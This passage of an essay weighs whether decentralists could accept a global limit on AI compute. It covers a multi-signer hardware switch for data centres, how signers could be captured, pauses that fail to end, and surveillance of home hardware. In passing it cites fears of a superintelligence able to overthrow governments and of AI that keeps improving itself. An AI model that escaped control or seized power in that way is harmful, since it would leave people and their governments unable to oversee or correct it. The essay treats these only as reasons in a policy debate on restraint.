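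Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for America to win the race and then limit China's machines takes the same idea further, and Buterin's dislike of it is understandable. During the race, each side would have a reason to skimp on safety, because the loser would have to obey the winner. If America won, it would write and enforce the limit, and no one would be strong enough to hold America to it. China could also read the plan in advance and sabotage American data centers while it still had the chance.

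Export controls have a respectable defense. They already exist and don't need China's consent, whereas an equal limit requires a treaty and equipment that isn't ready. They also keep compute in countries with courts and elections, which has some value even if those courts mostly protect the countries' own citizens. And China may be more willing to negotiate while it's behind. A decentralist could accept the controls on those grounds as a temporary bargaining tool, provided America intended to trade them for an equal limit.

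It is less clear whether decentralist values help the bargaining. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcast host Patel (2026) expected a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil but found that they agreed on a lot. Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. But both thought America should stop antagonizing China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. This is a practical argument for equal treatment that doesn't depend on a dislike of central power.

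A country could also limit its own AI development before others do. *America First*, a newsletter article, asks whether the United States could slow AI without waiting for other countries, given that none of them can currently produce a frontier model. Such a limit would be unequal, but Buterin's complaint about export controls wouldn't apply, because a government that restricts only its own companies isn't claiming that it alone can be trusted. Power would tend to spread as other countries caught up, but the limit would probably be short-lived, because American support for it would fall as China got closer.

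### A protocol or a ruler

Decentralists can accept strict rules. Bitcoin's software allows only 21 million coins ever to exist, and its users regard that limit as protection against governments that print money. Part of its appeal is that nobody can make exceptions to it. A limit on compute that was public, fixed and the same for everyone would be similar in many ways. On this view, anyone who trusts the coin limit more than a central banker should also trust a hardware rule more than a regulator.

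The best reply is that a pause needs somebody's judgment, whereas Bitcoin's limit applies automatically, without anyone having to decide whether there is an inflation emergency. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates three things that safe development depends on: progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back when necessary. The weekly signature automates part of holding back, but three institutions would still have to evaluate the risk from ambiguous evidence and under enormous pressure. In that respect they closely resemble rulers, although they could only order "run" or "stop".

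A permanent cap on the compute in any training run would be closer to a protocol, because nobody would need to declare an emergency. But someone would have to keep adjusting it, and unlike Buterin's design, it would constrain developers in ordinary years. I don't see how a limit could be fully automatic and also leave developers fully unconstrained until it is needed.

The second argument for compatibility is that a world without limits might not stay decentralized. Dickens (2026) observes in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligence could change that, and people would then keep their civil liberties only if whoever controlled it let them. If so, decentralists who reject every limit to avoid three powerful signers may end up with a single owner of a superintelligence.

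Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless AI slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Someone who accepts even a tenth of that figure has to compare the danger of a captured signer with about a 3 percent chance, within a year, of something much more powerful than any signer.

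Accelerationists would reply that the danger comes from one party having the technology first, so the remedy is to give it to everybody. Dickens takes the idea of a personal AI for each person seriously, as a fallback if his preferred pause doesn't happen. But he says it won't come about automatically, and he warns that spreading AI increases the risk of catastrophe through competition. A stronger reply is that an equal limit may protect whoever is already ahead. If every processor has to run at 5 percent of full speed, a company with twenty times as many chips as its rival still has twenty times as much compute. It also keeps its best models and its staff. A limit that treats all chips equally isn't especially fair to people, so decentralists would have good reason to also ask for measures such as access for smaller developers during the pause.

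### Capturing the signers

An obvious objection is that the three signers would become very valuable targets. Governments would try to fill their boards with loyalists, companies would lobby them, and courts could give them orders, as a court did after Arbitrum's council froze stolen ether. In 2025 Buterin himself worried that powerful actors were pursuing tribal interests more openly than before, a trend that would make it harder to name any international body that everyone would trust for ten years.

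A signer could also change course without being captured. According to *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026), Buterin broke with the Future of Life Institute because its direction diverged significantly from the technical plans it had originally shown him. He could break with the institute, but people who lost faith in a signer would have no other to turn to.

The best reply is to use more signers and require fewer of them to agree. For any such scheme,

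signatures needed to run + refusals needed to stop = number of bodies + 1.

If three bodies must all sign, running takes three signatures and stopping takes one refusal. If any five of nine bodies can sign, running takes five signatures and stopping takes five refusals. As an illustration, suppose each body independently has a 10 percent chance of falling under the control of one hostile government.

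| Rule | Chance the government can stop every machine | Chance it can keep machines running through a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 27 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 5-of-9 | about 0.09 percent | about 0.09 percent |

The larger group is about as good at preventing a waiver and far better at preventing one government from holding the world's data centers hostage. But a very powerful government might influence several bodies at once, which would make the real figures much worse. Five bodies also have to agree before anything stops, and they might have only days after a warning. A safety advocate would therefore probably want to require fewer refusals, while a decentralist would want to require more. They could compromise, since they disagree about a number.

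A captured signer would also have narrower powers than most government agencies. It couldn't read anyone's data, single out an opponent, or run a machine by itself. But the power to stop every AI data center in the world would still be enough for blackmail.

### From data centers to everything else

Another objection is that once a switch exists, people will find other uses for it. Officials might first want to stop a runaway AI, then a model that helps terrorists, then one that infringes copyright, and each step would look small. The range of hardware covered could also grow, even without bad intent. In 2023, the United States tightened export controls aimed mainly at data-center chips, but Nvidia's best gaming card was fast enough to exceed the new performance thresholds too.

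Buterin's answer for laptops is that the weekly signature would annoy people too much. A better answer for the other uses is that the switch is too blunt. Because it allows no exemptions, an official who wanted to use it to enforce copyright or silence one dissident would have to shut down most of the world's AI. This makes the switch hard to abuse, though it also makes a pause very disruptive.

More selective hardware, such as a flexHEG, lacks this protection because it could enforce whatever rule its controllers approved next. Someone most concerned with avoiding disruption will prefer the flexible design, while someone most concerned with abuse should prefer the crude one.

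Even the crude switch protects people for only one generation of hardware, because data centers replace their chips every few years and a legislature could require the next version to do more. The chip itself couldn't prevent that, so public opposition would have to.

### A pause that doesn't end

Governments are often slow to give up emergency powers, and an expiry date does little good if the party that wants to keep the powers can extend it alone. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which sounds like the kind of time limit Buterin recommends. But presidents have renewed the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

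In a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the "freedom tag" thought experiment, worries that restraint could become entrenched. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without radically better medicine. Under many assumptions, he favors reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. But he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom has spent decades writing about extinction, so neither decentralists nor safety advocates should dismiss this worry as accelerationist propaganda.

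The fear that a pause would last has some basis, since some supporters, including Alexander, hope it will. He says so openly, but a signer who shared his view might see no reason to end a two-year pause on time.

A pause could also last longer than anyone intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances because chips improve and investors keep spending more. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave and only the improvement in chips would remain. wolajacy predicts that the result would probably be an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. wolajacy also believes that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and if that is right, a pause is an unacceptable gamble.

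wolajacy's own argument partly supports Katja Grace's reply that people wouldn't forget about something so useful. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. Even a total collapse in enthusiasm would then delay AI without preventing it. Twenty years is a terrible delay for someone who is 75 and hoping for a cure, though, so the reply is much better against "forever" than against Bostrom's worry about people who are alive now.

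A chip that releases itself after two years would protect better than a promise against signers who refuse to end a pause. Extending the pause would then require a majority of the signers to agree again, ideally with new members. Supporters of a permanent ban would dislike this, but they could try to win a new agreement when the old one expired.

### Home computers and the researchers who use them

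The hardest objection is that a limit on large data centers could eventually require surveillance of small ones. If people learn to train dangerous models on scattered gaming computers, inspectors will have to look for them in people's homes. Some proposed treaties would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, whatever hardware it uses. Enforcing such a ban could mean monitoring people as well as chips, and might extend to students working only on paper. Verdon has predicted roughly this.

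danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, gives the best reply. The author thinks the biggest present danger is AI that repeatedly improves itself, and that stopping this means stopping frontier development, which is "a very specific ask". It doesn't require a ban on open weights or data centers. Current open models aren't capable enough to start the process, and laboratories behind the frontier don't have the compute to do it with them. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion. But the claim about compute is widely shared, and it means that a useful limit could leave almost everyone's hardware alone at present.

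It won't stay that way if laptops catch up as quickly as Buterin expects. Keeping the limit effective would then require the kill switches that he has ruled out. A decentralist who accepts a limit today should therefore decide in advance what happens then. The agreement could include a clause ending the limit once it can no longer work without monitoring personal devices. That would ease the fear of surveillance and give everyone a rough deadline for building better defenses. Safety advocates might reply that the most dangerous time to lift a limit is when anyone can build what it was meant to prevent. They could be right, and if the defenses weren't ready, I don't think any arrangement would satisfy both sides.

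### Who could say yes

Buterin has more or less said that he could accept a limit that met enough of these conditions. Someone who believes that people may run any code on any machine they own, at any scale and regardless of the danger to others, would object to any limit, even one with more signers or an expiry date.

Fewer prominent opponents clearly belong in that second group than their slogans suggest. Armstrong argued mainly from the effects of regulation, which strong enough evidence of danger could outweigh. Voorhees wants to protect people's ability to think in private with an AI's help, which a limit only on new frontier training would still allow. Even Verdon conceded to Connor Leahy that a ban could sometimes be justified.

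There are probably also people who would accept a limit that met all six conditions but are sure that no real one ever will. They may be right about some of the institutions, and in an actual vote they would side with those who reject limits on principle. But the two groups would answer differently if asked which change would win their support. If someone answers "nine signers, and a chip that releases itself after two years", engineers and diplomats can find out whether they can meet those terms.
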